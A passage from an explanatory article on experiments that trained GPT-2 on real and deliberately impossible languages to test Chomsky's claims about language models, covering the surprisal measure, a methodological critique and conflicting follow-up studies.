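Linguists know of no language with a rule like the last one. Grammatical rules refer to phrases and their parts, not to numbered positions such as the fourth word. But the rule is regular, and a program that could learn any pattern equally well should have no trouble learning it.

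Kallini and colleagues trained a separate copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from scratch on each language. They tested the copies repeatedly during training to see how quickly each one learned. Their basic measure was surprisal, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next:

Surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. Perplexity, the usual score for a language model, is 2 raised to the average surprisal, so a lower score is better.

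GPT-2 learned English better than the scrambled languages, and it did worse as the scrambling became more thorough. The result for fresh random orders proves little, because that scrambling destroys information that no learner could recover. The fixed rearrangements are a fairer test. Anyone who knows the rule can turn each sentence back into English, so a perfect learner would predict the whole sentence exactly as well as before, but GPT-2 predicted it less well.

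The counting rule hardly changed overall perplexity because the languages differ only in the position of one marker, so the researchers looked at the marker itself. GPT-2 predicted it better when it came straight after the verb than when it came four words later. With the natural rule, the model was also quicker to treat a sentence with a missing marker as unlikely. It learned the counting rule to a considerable extent, but less easily than the natural one, which contradicts the claim that the two are equally easy to learn.

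Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a flaw in this comparison. The marker is next to the verb in the comparison language but several words away in the impossible one. GPT-2 may learn nearby patterns more easily, whether or not they involve counting. A better test would compare the counting rule with one that puts the marker after a whole phrase, such as the verb's object, so that both markers are some distance from the verb. The objection is convincing, and it applies to the part of the experiment that mattered most to linguists.

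Later studies disagreed about how general the result was. In *Anything Goes?*, Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on 12 languages and altered versions of them. It usually learned a real language more easily than its impossible versions, but it learned some impossible languages more easily than some real ones. Later that year, Imry Ziv, Katzir and colleagues tested a wider set of languages and alterations in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*. In most pairs, GPT-2 learned the real language and its altered version equally easily. They concluded that GPT-2 does not share the human preferences that shape languages.

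The experiments have not settled whether Chomsky was right about language models, and all of them used a small, old model. But they have changed the argument, because linguists and NLP researchers can now test, criticise and retest a claim that Chomsky and his co-authors stated as fact. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, told Quanta Magazine that questions which used to be largely philosophical had suddenly become testable.

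Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, two of Kallini's co-authors, take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They reject both the view that LLMs can teach linguists nothing and the view that LLMs have made linguistic theory unnecessary. They think the models should make linguists reconsider what children need to know from birth. But saying what a model has learned still requires a description of the structure of language, just as Kallini and colleagues needed a theory of grammar to decide which languages were impossible.

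The two fields are in closer contact than the citation figures suggest, but mostly in studying LLMs rather than building them. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled one of the Transformer's inventors emphasising, almost as a provocation, that its design used no insights about language. McCoy told Quanta that he would most enjoy working on obscure aspects of grammar and human thought. He said such work can contribute to AI, but the path is "pretty long".
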